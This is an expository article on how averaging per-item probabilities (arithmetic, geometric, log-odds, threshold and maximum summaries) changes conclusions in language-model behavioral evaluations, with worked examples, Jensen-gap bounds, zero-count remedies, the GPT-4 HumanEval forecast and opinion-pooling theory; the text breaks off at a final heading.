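# How the way per-item probabilities are averaged changes conclusions about model behavior

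## Per-item probabilities and five ways to summarise them

A behavioral evaluation tests how often a language model does a particular thing, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, refusing a request, or answering an exam question correctly. Researchers give the model a list of questions or prompts, each called an *item*, and record what happens on each. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the full result on an item is a probability rather than a yes or no. This *per-item probability* is the chance that the model's output shows the behavior (or is correct).

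Two lists of several hundred probabilities are hard to compare directly, so evaluators reduce each model's list to one number, usually some kind of average. Different averages of the same lists can rank two models in opposite orders, even if the evaluator knows every per-item probability exactly.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses an item from a set of tests for corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to let people modify it. The model reads that someone would like to change it so that it speaks in more slang, and is asked whether it consents. It can answer (A) for yes or (B) for no, and the per-item probability in this example is the chance that it answers (A).

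### Reading the probability, or counting outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. These are the token probabilities, and the software normally picks the next token at random according to them.

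On a multiple-choice item the evaluator can simply read the answer off this distribution, at the point where the model is about to write the letter. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes the logit a of the answer that shows the behavior and the logit b of the opposite answer, and rescales so that the two probabilities sum to one:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For example, logits of 2 and 1 give a p of 0.73. This takes only one run of the model and has no sampling noise. But the rescaling discards the probability the model gave to other tokens, including the opening words of a refusal. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found that the probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers. Its warning is strongest for sensitive topics, where refusals are likely.

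*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found closer agreement than earlier work. It asked models for ratings and compared each written rating with the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. The two correlated at between .77 and .99, depending on the model and the question, and nearly all the probability fell on valid answers. So the weighted average can be a good stand-in for the written rating when a model keeps to the requested format, though at a correlation of .77 the two can still differ a fair amount on single items.

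The alternative is to have the model answer the same item many times and count how often the behavior appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the "elicitation probability" of a query in this way, as the probability that a sampled output has the behavior. Counting works for free text as well as for letters, provided someone or something can judge each output. The number of samples needed rises steeply for rare behaviors, which is partly why Jones and colleagues use token probabilities for most of their experiments.

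Counting is often the only choice with current models. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so its probability of giving a particular answer is a sum over all the chains it could write, each weighted by its own probability. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out this sum and distinguishes it from the probability the same model gives the answer without thinking. Nobody can list every chain, so evaluators sample some and count the answers. Some providers also withhold or limit token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini stopped returning them from version 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude never returned them, and OpenAI cut the number of top tokens it reports from 20 to 5 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

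Some studies mix the methods. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) drew ten samples per prompt in the one experiment that included closed models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the experiments that used only open-weight models, they read the probabilities of the labels (A) and (B).

### The five summaries

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the per-item probabilities on n items, and ln for the natural logarithm.

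The *arithmetic mean* is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. It is also called the marginal probability, because it equals the chance that a randomly drawn item, answered once, yields the behavior. It is the figure to use for estimating how often the behavior will occur over many uses that resemble the items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this resemblance explicit by treating the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, whose mean the evaluation estimates.

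Research on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make a behavior more or less likely, mostly uses the arithmetic mean. Panickssery and colleagues used it, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) and Raj still do. In Panickssery and colleagues' results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the mean over 50 corrigibility items rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector. The 0.57 could come from fifty items all near 0.57, or from 28 or 29 items near one and the rest near zero.

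The *mean log-probability* is (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n. Its exponential is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). The product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ is the chance that the model shows the behavior on every item when it answers each one once and independently. The geometric mean converts this chance to a per-item rate, so it measures how dependably the behavior appears across all the items. A single item with a probability near zero lowers the geometric mean sharply, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero.

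The *mean log-odds* replaces each p by ln(p / (1 − p)) before averaging. Log-odds are 0 at one half, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −4.6 at 0.01. On a two-answer item, ln(p / (1 − p)) equals a − b, the gap between the model's two logits. The average measures how far the logits lean toward the behavior on a typical item, and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns an average m back into a probability. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, chose this measure because they expected the logit gap to respond more linearly to changes in the model's activations. They add that the probability always rises with the gap, so both measures put cases in the same order. The order is the same for single items but can differ for averages.

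The *share above half* is the fraction of items with p greater than 1/2, meaning the behavior is the likelier of two answers. This fraction of items would show the behavior if the model always gave its likelier answer. That happens at a sampling temperature of zero, a common setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. In an example from Miller, the per-item probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so their arithmetic mean is 2/3. At temperature zero the model is the same, but each item's probability rounds to 0 or 1 and the score becomes 3/4.

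Benchmark accuracy is often calculated much like the share of items with a probability above half. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) documents the standard method, in which software takes the most probable answer as the model's choice and marks it right or wrong. With four options, that answer may have a probability below half. Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the probability of the correct answer when they tested their steered models on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. Raj reports plain accuracy on the same benchmark. If steering lowered a model's probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6 on every question, Panickssery and colleagues' score would drop by 30 points and Raj's would not change.

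The cutoff can be any value, not only one half. Jones and colleagues define a "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose probability is above a chosen threshold. *Bloom*, a tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), offers the same choice between counting and averaging, but with grades instead of probabilities. One model grades another's conversations from 1 to 10 for the presence of a behavior, and users can report either the share of conversations that score 7 or more or the average score.

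The last summary is the *largest value*, max(p₁, …, pₙ), which is the probability of the behavior on the item most likely to elicit it. The maximum tends to grow as items are added, so it allows fair comparison only between item sets of equal size. A top quantile avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues use the level that only the top 1/n of all queries reach. For example, the 99th percentile indicates roughly what to expect from the worst of a hundred queries.

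### Two models and four items

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Model A has the same moderate probability on every item, while model B has a high probability on three items and a probability near zero on the last.

| | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-item probabilities | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.600 | 0.678 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.600 | 0.292 | A |
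| Mean log-odds, as a probability | 0.600 | 0.622 | B |
| Share above half | 100% | 75% | A |
| Largest value | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |

Which model shows the behavior more depends on the summary chosen. B is more likely to show it on an item picked at random, but A is far more likely to show it on all four items, with a probability of about 13% against 0.7% for B. Counting the summaries on which B leads, three of the five in the table, doesn't settle the question because the count depends on which summaries the table includes.

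Small changes can alter the pattern. If B's last probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, its arithmetic mean falls only from 0.678 to 0.675, but its mean log-odds now correspond to a probability of 0.480, well below A's 0.600. The arithmetic mean is still higher for B, while the mean log-odds are higher for A, so Tan and colleagues' point about order does not hold for averages.

The geometric mean can also rank A above B on both the presence and the absence of the behavior. If we measure absence using the original numbers, each p becomes 1 − p, and the geometric means are 0.400 for A and 0.177 for B. The arithmetic mean and the mean log-odds cannot rank A higher both times, because swapping the two answers changes an arithmetic mean of m to 1 − m and reverses the sign of the mean log-odds.

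All this assumes exact probabilities, but estimating them from counts introduces errors that affect the five summaries unevenly. Suppose an evaluator draws ten outputs per item from each model. All ten outputs on B's last item will lack the behavior about 90% of the time. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the evaluator then has to add a small constant before taking logs, and the size of that constant largely determines the result. An item at 0.6 shows the behavior in six or more of ten outputs only 63% of the time, so A's measured share of items above half would average 63% instead of 100%, against 75% for B, which reverses the ranking. A's largest observed rate would average about 0.76 instead of 0.6, because the maximum selects whichever item's rate happened to come out highest.

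The arithmetic mean has none of these problems. Even one output per item gives the right figure on average, and more outputs only reduce the noise, up to a limit. In Miller's example, with item difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one output per item to two cuts the variance of the mean by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions the evaluator drew. Being easy to estimate is a decent practical reason for the arithmetic mean's popularity, but it doesn't show whether the marginal probability is the quantity an evaluator wants.

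### Tokens within an answer, items within a test

Papers also use "mean log-probability" for an average within a single answer. The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of its token probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because they have more factors below one. Many evaluators therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens or, as Biderman and colleagues describe, by the number of bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

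Dividing by the number of tokens can change which answer scores higher. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 in a two-token answer and 0.7 in a four-token answer. The short answer has the higher total probability (0.25 against 0.24), but the long one has the higher probability per token (0.7 against 0.5). *AgentHabit* (2026), which scores descriptions of different lengths, uses the mean per token as its main measure and repeats the selection with the plain sum as a check.

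This averaging happens *within one answer* and determines the model's answer or score on a single item. The five summaries then average *across items*, and can use a different rule. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, Raj compares the endings by their mean token log-likelihood, marks the winning ending right or wrong, and then takes the share of correct items. A disastrous item therefore counts as just one wrong answer, even though the method uses log-likelihoods, whereas it could drag down the whole score under a geometric mean across items. The per-token figure is also no longer the chance that the model writes the whole answer, which is 0.24 rather than 0.7 for the four-token answer above.

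Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, combines the two steps. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The average pools the tokens of all documents, so long documents count more than short ones. Weighting also matters when items are grouped. MMLU has 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues report that switching between averaging over all questions and averaging over subject scores changes the result by several percentage points. Papers often don't state which average they use.

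## The log of the mean and the mean of the logs

In the four-item example, model B has an arithmetic mean of 0.678 and a geometric mean of 0.292. The arithmetic mean is always at least as large as the geometric mean, so the log of the mean probability is always at least as large as the mean of the log-probabilities. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the difference between the two log values is the *Jensen gap*. For model B, the log of the mean is −0.389 and the mean of the logs is −1.230, so the gap is 0.841. The exponential of the gap, here 2.32, is the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean.

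### A proof with a tangent line

The curve of the natural logarithm bends downward everywhere, so a straight line that touches it at one point lies above it at every other point. Let m be the arithmetic mean of the per-item probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, all of them above zero. The line that touches the curve at m has slope 1/m, so for every item

ln pᵢ ≤ ln m + (pᵢ − m) / m

Now average both sides over the items. The left side becomes the mean of the logs. On the right side the differences pᵢ − m add up to zero, because m is the mean, and only ln m is left:

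(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n ≤ ln m

The line and the curve meet only at m, so the two sides are equal only if every item has the same probability. Model A assigns 0.6 to all four items, so it has no gap.

The gap is the average vertical distance between the line and the curve, so the same picture shows which items produce it. In model B, each item with probability 0.9 lies 0.044 below the line, and the item with probability 0.01 lies 3.231 below it. That one item therefore produces 96% of the gap.

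The gap also appears in work on ensembles, groups of neural networks whose predictions researchers average. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure how much the networks disagree. The loss of the averaged prediction equals the average loss of the separate networks minus the gap, and the gap is zero only when all the networks make the same prediction. The algebra is the same as in an evaluation, although the average is over several models on one input rather than over many items for one model.

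### How large the gap is

Write L = −ln p for the loss on an item, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the losses across items. The mean probability is then E[exp(−L)], where E stands for the average over items. Taking out the mean loss gives

E[exp(−L)] = exp(−μ) × E[exp(−(L − μ))]

The exponential exp(−d) has the expansion 1 − d + d²/2 − d³/6 + …, and here d is L − μ. On averaging, the term in d vanishes and d² becomes the variance, so

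E[exp(−L)] = exp(−μ) × (1 + σ²/2 + …)

Since ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, taking logs gives

ln E[exp(−L)] = −μ + σ²/2 + higher terms

The left side is the log of the mean probability, and −μ is the mean of the logs. So the gap between them is, to a first approximation, half the variance of the losses.

Two items with losses of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 2, and exp(−2) is 0.135, but their mean probability is (0.368 + 0.050) / 2 = 0.209. The variance of the losses is 1, so the approximation gives a mean probability of exp(−1.5) = 0.223, which is a little too high but much closer than 0.135.

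The average loss does not determine the mean probability. Two items with losses of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 2 and a mean probability of 0.209, while two items that both have a loss of 2 have the same average loss but a mean probability of only 0.135. Average loss can even improve while the mean probability gets worse. If further training changed the losses from 1 and 3 to 1.9 and 1.9, the average loss would improve from 2 to 1.9, but the mean probability would fall from 0.209 to 0.150. Anyone who predicts accuracy from average loss has to account for this gap, and one forecasting method corrects for it by grouping similar items into clusters.

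The half-variance rule is exact if the losses follow a normal distribution. Losses can't be exactly normal, because a probability is at most one and so a loss is never negative, but the rule is still good when the losses are close together. It fails badly for model B, whose losses are 0.105 three times and 4.605 once. Their variance is 3.80, so the rule gives a gap of 1.90 instead of 0.84, which implies an impossible mean probability of 1.95. More terms of the expansion don't fix the error here, since adding the third-order term lowers the estimated gap to 0.47 and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.07.

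Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, give limits that hold for any spread. They use the variance S² of the probabilities themselves, instead of the variance of the losses, along with the smallest and largest probability. With m for the mean again, define

h(x) = (ln m − ln x) / (x − m)² + 1 / (m(x − m))

The gap then lies between S² × h(largest p) and S² × h(smallest p). Liao and Berg tested these limits on 100 random numbers between 10 and 100, with an arithmetic mean of 54.83 and a geometric mean of 47.51. The ratio of the means was 1.154, which fell between the limits of 1.075 and 1.331.

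For model B, the same formula puts the gap between 0.13 and 1.08. The upper limit depends on the smallest probability. As that probability approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, but the variance of the probabilities barely changes. Lowering the probability of B's last item from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the variance by 2% but raises the gap from 0.84 to 1.41.

### Perplexity and the weight of one item

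The mean log-probability has a long history in language modeling, mostly in the form of perplexity. Ueberla (1994), in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, starts from the probabilities that a model gives to the successive words of a test text, takes their geometric mean as the natural measure of how well the model predicts words, and defines perplexity as the reciprocal of that mean:

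perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Any model with a perplexity of 50 finds the text as hard to predict as a guess among 50 equally likely words. If we treat the items in the earlier example as words, model A has a perplexity of 1.67 and model B has a perplexity of 3.42, although the reciprocal of B's arithmetic mean is only 1.48.

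The geometric mean suits this purpose because a speech recognizer has to get a whole sequence of words right. Ueberla adds that perplexity usually tracks recognition accuracy closely, though researchers have reported exceptions, partly because perplexity doesn't reflect which words sound alike.

To find a model's weak points, Ueberla defines the "impact" of a group of words as its share of the total log-probability. Improvements would help most in groups with a large impact. Ueberla identified unknown words as one of the weak points, and a new treatment of them improved the model by 14% to 21%. By the same measure, the last of model B's four items has an impact of 94%. That is useful to someone looking for faults to fix, but for someone who wants to know how often a model shows a behavior, it means that one item almost entirely determines the summary.

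When one of n probabilities, p, changes by a small amount d, the arithmetic mean changes by d/n and the mean log-probability changes by about d/(np). Raising one item's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore adds as much to the mean log-probability as raising another's from 0.45 to 0.9, but the second change adds 45 times as much to the arithmetic mean.

Adding items dilutes this effect but puts no limit on it. Suppose 99 items have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The arithmetic mean is 0.891, and no single item among a hundred could lower it by more than 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.57. If the odd item had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the geometric mean would be 0.80, even though the change makes no practical difference to anyone using the model.

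### When an item shows no successes

An evaluator who estimates probabilities by counting successes can get an estimate of zero even when the true probability is positive. An item with p = 0.01, for example, has a 37% chance of showing no success in 100 tries (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). The logarithm of the estimate is then undefined, and one such item makes the geometric mean of the whole test zero. Probabilities read from the softmax function avoid this problem because in principle they are never exactly zero.

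The estimate is also off when there are some successes. Let q be the observed share of successes in n tries. Expanding the logarithm around the true p gives

ln q ≈ ln p + (q − p)/p − (q − p)²/(2p²)

On average, the middle term is zero and (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so the estimated log is too low by about (1 − p)/(2np). This is a second Jensen gap, across repeated samples of one item rather than across different items. With 100 tries, the bias is 0.005 for an item with p = 0.5 and 0.045 for one with p = 0.1. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) proves a general version of the formula for averages of quantities that stay above some positive minimum. Success counts don't meet this condition because each failure contributes a zero, so for them the formula is only an approximation, and it requires the expected number of successes, np, to be well above one.

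No formula for estimating the logarithm from a count out of n tries can remove the bias, because the formula's average result is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, and the logarithm is not a polynomial. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, make this point about computer models of human behavior, which researchers can often test only by simulating responses and counting matches. They compare the situation to a gambler who has lost 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The machine's chance of paying out is probably below a few percent, but the gambler cannot tell whether it is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to keep playing, but it changes the logarithm a great deal.

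Testing more items doesn't remove the bias either. As van Opheusden and colleagues point out, when log-probabilities are summed over many items, the random error grows with the square root of the number of items but the bias grows in direct proportion to it, so with enough items the bias exceeds the random error. In their setting, a single response with a probability of 1/(2n) or less can shift the total by a point or more. Researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another, so a handful of rare responses could reverse a comparison.

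### Dropping items, floors and priors

Evaluators can handle a zero count in a few ways, the simplest of which is to *drop the item*. The average then covers only items on which the model succeeded at least once. Dropping zeros also makes the estimate too high instead of too low. For an item with p = 0.01 and 100 tries, the average log over runs with at least one success corresponds to a probability of about 0.014. If two models fail on different items, dropping each model's zeros means that their averages cover different sets of items.

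A second remedy is a *floor*, a small value that replaces zero. Ueberla similarly smooths word probabilities by adding a small constant baseline. Van Opheusden and colleagues use a floor that shrinks as the number of tries grows. For k successes in n tries, they estimate the log as ln((k + 1)/(n + 1)), so a zero count becomes a probability of 1/(n + 1). They use this estimate in the version of fixed sampling that they test against their own method, which keeps sampling until the first success.

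The third is a *beta prior*, a distribution with two parameters, α and β, that expresses which probabilities the evaluator thought plausible before seeing any data. After k successes in n tries, the average of ln p under the updated distribution is

ψ(k + α) − ψ(n + α + β)

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that is close to the logarithm for large arguments. This is always finite if α is above zero. With α = β = 1 the prior treats all probabilities as equally likely. Smaller values of α put more weight on probabilities near zero.

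To compare the remedies, suppose that three items have a known probability of 0.9 and a fourth shows no success in 100 tries.

| Remedy | Value used for the fourth item | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | none | 0.900 |
| (k + 1)/(n + 1) | 0.0099 | 0.291 |
| Beta prior, α = β = 1 | 0.0055 | 0.252 |
| Beta prior, α = β = 1/2 | 0.0014 | 0.179 |
| Floor of 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.164 |
| Floor of 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.029 |
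| Beta prior, α = β = 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.022 |

Moving the floor from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ changes the geometric mean 5.6-fold, because 1,000^(1/4) is 5.6. The result depends just as much on the choice of prior, although priors look more principled and do force the evaluator to state an assumption. This happens because, as Van Opheusden and colleagues explain, the count is almost certain to be zero whenever p is far below 1/n. The data then contain almost no information about the logarithm of p, so the prior determines the estimate.

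The count does rule out the top row. Zero successes in 100 tries makes any probability above about 3% implausible at the usual 95% level, so the geometric mean of all four items is between 0 and 0.38. The same data place the arithmetic mean between 0.675 and 0.682. An evaluator would need far more samples of the fourth item to estimate the geometric mean as precisely.

Economists face the same difficulty with outcomes such as earnings or hours worked, which are zero for some people. Many average log(1 + Y) or a similar function of the outcome Y and read a change in that average as a percentage. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a treatment changes the share of people with a zero outcome, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by changing the units, such as from dollars to cents. Multiplying the outcome by a factor a shifts the estimate by roughly ln(a) times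 the change in the share of nonzero outcomes. Chen and Roth also replicated recent papers from the *American Economic Review*. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100% of its original size.

Floors on probabilities behave the same way. Suppose a steering vector raises the success count from zero to something positive on 10% of the items. Lowering the floor from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ then adds 0.69 to the measured rise in mean log-probability, which doubles the apparent improvement factor in the geometric mean even though the model's behavior is the same. Checking whether a result holds under a different floor is therefore mostly an indirect way of checking how many items moved off zero.

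Chen and Roth recommend choosing a quantity that fits the question. One option is the change in the ordinary mean as a percentage of the starting mean, which for an evaluation is the ratio of two arithmetic means. Another is to state how much a move from zero to a positive value is worth. A third is to estimate two effects separately, one on the share of zeros and one on the size of the outcome among cases that are positive both with and without the treatment. The third option is easier for AI evaluators than for economists, who see each person only with or only without the treatment. An evaluator can run the same item under both conditions, then report the number of items with no successes and the average log change on the rest. Which items count as zero depends on the number of samples, so that number belongs in the report too.

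### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability

The best-known forecast based on a mean of logs is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI wanted to predict its abilities using only much smaller models. Researchers already knew that a well-trained language model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation used to train it (the "compute"), and OpenAI looked for a measure of coding ability that would change as predictably.

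It used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests. There are 164 problems, according to *HumanEval on Latest GPT Models* (2024). The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests, so it is a per-item probability that one estimates by counting. With C for compute and P for a set of problems, OpenAI found that approximately

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

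where α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The left side is the average loss if one treats passing the tests as the correct answer. As compute grows it shrinks toward zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each tenfold increase in compute halved the left side from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5, the geometric mean of the pass rates would climb from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%.

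OpenAI ran into the zero-count problem. Because very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate", it restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of samples. It suspected that the power law holds for all HumanEval problems, but could not test this on the ones that small models never solved.

OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4's performance before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets of difficulty, based on how smaller models had done on them. Those models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI chose to plot the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other five were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket.

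A mean of logs is most sensitive to one unexpectedly low pass rate when the bucket is otherwise near-perfect, which may be part of the reason. If 25 easy problems each have a predicted pass rate of 0.95, but the model passes one of them only 10% of the time, the average loss almost triples, from 0.05 to 0.14, while the average pass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.92. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

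Restricting the analysis to solved problems could also have distorted the fit. A problem at the edge of a small model's ability is included only if the model happened to solve it at least once, so small models look somewhat better than they are. That would flatten the fitted curve and make the forecast for a large model too pessimistic. On the easiest bucket, however, the forecast was too optimistic, and small models are unlikely to have failed every attempt on many problems there.

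The result is fairly strong evidence that a large model's performance can follow a regular trend, since OpenAI committed to the numbers in advance. It is weaker as a forecast of the benchmark score. GPT-4's eventual score of 67.0% on HumanEval is an ordinary average over problems, and a predicted mean log pass rate gives only a lower limit for such an average because of the Jensen gap. Sorting problems by difficulty probably narrowed that gap by keeping the pass rates within each bucket similar. The forecast also left out the problems that small models could not solve at all, which matter most to anyone who wants advance warning of a new ability.

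Later forecasters mostly either fit accuracy to compute directly or predict the loss on the task first and then predict accuracy from that loss, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets around zero scores by giving small models hints. Its median error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

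## What opinion pooling says about averaging probabilities

*Opinion pooling* combines the probabilities that several experts give for the same event into a single probability for the group. Statisticians were debating how to do this long before anyone evaluated a language model. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is the classic review, and Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) is a more recent introduction. The field has produced good arguments for averaging the logarithms of probabilities, but an evaluator can apply them to per-item probabilities only if test items are enough like experts.

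### The linear and logarithmic pools

Dietrich and List imagine three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The obvious compromise is the average, 0.5. More generally, let pᵢ(x) be the probability that expert i gives to outcome x, and let the weights w₁, …, wₙ be zero or more and add up to one. The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic mean:

P(x) = w₁ p₁(x) + … + wₙ pₙ(x)

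The *logarithmic pool* is a weighted geometric mean, divided by a number Z that makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one:

P(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

The geometric means for an event and its opposite must be divided by their sum to give probabilities. Suppose four experts judging the same event gave model B's numbers from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.292 for the event and 0.177 for its opposite. These add up to only 0.47, so they can't both be the group's probabilities. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.622 and 0.378.

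The mean log-odds gave the same 0.622 earlier. With two outcomes, Z cancels out of the odds, so the logarithmic pool averages log-odds, and forecasters often call it the geometric mean of odds. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) point out in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* that logarithmic pooling and averaging log-odds differ when there are three or more outcomes.

### Merging outcomes

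Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's weather. The first gives snow a probability of 0.8, rain 0.1 and dry weather 0.1. The second gives snow 0.1, rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.1. They disagree sharply about snow, but both put the chance of snow or rain at 0.9.

With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so the pooled chance of snow or rain is also 0.9. The logarithmic pool gives 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15, which makes the chance of snow or rain 0.85, lower than either forecaster's. If the forecasters had merged snow and rain into one outcome before pooling, the logarithmic pool would have given 0.9.

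A pool has the *marginalization* property if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool doesn't. Dietrich and List describe a closely related theorem, proved in 1980 and 1981 by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway. When there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both of these conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if all the experts hold identical opinions, the group holds them too. McConway also proved that the first condition is equivalent to the group's opinions staying the same when the list of events under discussion changes.

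That equivalence is the main practical argument for the linear pool. A committee can pool opinions on one event at a time, and the chair can't change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. Dietrich and List find the condition less convincing for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind". They see no reason why the group's probability for that combination should ignore what the experts think about snow and wind separately.

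The theorem doesn't apply to events with only two outcomes, because there are no outcomes to merge. In that case, averaging log-odds also meets both conditions. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for a yes-or-no event only when someone may later want to split the "yes" into kinds.

### Updating on shared evidence

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance of an event at 50% and 10%, and then both learn something that is nine times as likely if the event is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine, which raises their probabilities to 90% and 50%. The group could pool the experts' probabilities either before or after this update.

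| | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| Logarithmic pool | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether we update on the evidence before or after pooling. If the evidence multiplies every expert's odds by L, it multiplies their weighted geometric mean by L^(w₁ + … + wₙ), which is L because the weights add up to one. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity* because the group behaves like a single person who follows Bayes' rule. Dietrich and List argue for it on the grounds that someone could otherwise influence the group by choosing when to disclose evidence.

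Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian pool under certain regularity conditions. Its advocates sometimes omit the conditions, which slightly overstates the result. Without further conditions, the weights may also depend systematically on the experts' opinions, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe all the pools that qualify in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and not obviously compelling.

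External Bayesianity also assumes that the evidence doesn't change the experts' weights, which is debatable. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was true and a 10% chance if it was false. The first expert should then have given the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the second only 18%. The first expert predicted it better and arguably deserves more weight afterwards. If the weights change in proportion to these predictions, from one half each to 0.735 and 0.265, the linear pool gives 79% whether the experts' probabilities are averaged before or after updating on the evidence.

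### Staying close to the experts

A third way to choose a pool is to look for the distribution that is closest to all the experts' distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum covers all outcomes. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it becomes large if q gives a tiny probability to something that p makes likely. It isn't symmetric, so one can measure from each expert to the pool or from the pool to each expert. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, explain that the linear pool minimizes the weighted average in the first direction and the logarithmic pool minimizes it in the second.

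A little algebra shows why. Let m be the linear pool, g the logarithmic pool and P any candidate for the group's distribution. Then

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖P) = KL(m‖P) + a term that does not involve P

Σ wᵢ KL(P‖pᵢ) = KL(P‖g) − ln Z

A divergence is never negative, so the best choice is P = m in the first line and P = g in the second. In the second line, −ln Z is the disagreement that remains after the best compromise, and it is zero only if the experts agree.

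For example, suppose that one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%.

| | Pooled probability | Average divergence, experts to pool | Average divergence, pool to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.04% | 0.074 | 0.043 |

The first direction penalizes a pool for giving almost no probability to something an expert considers possible, so the linear pool stays fairly near the 10%. The second penalizes a pool for giving substantial probability to something an expert nearly rules out, which pulls the logarithmic pool toward the 0.1%. Koliander and colleagues derive a family of pools from related divergences, including the harmonic mean. The choice of average therefore depends on how one measures closeness to the experts. Different scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known, similarly lead to different pools.

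### Sevilla and Mennen

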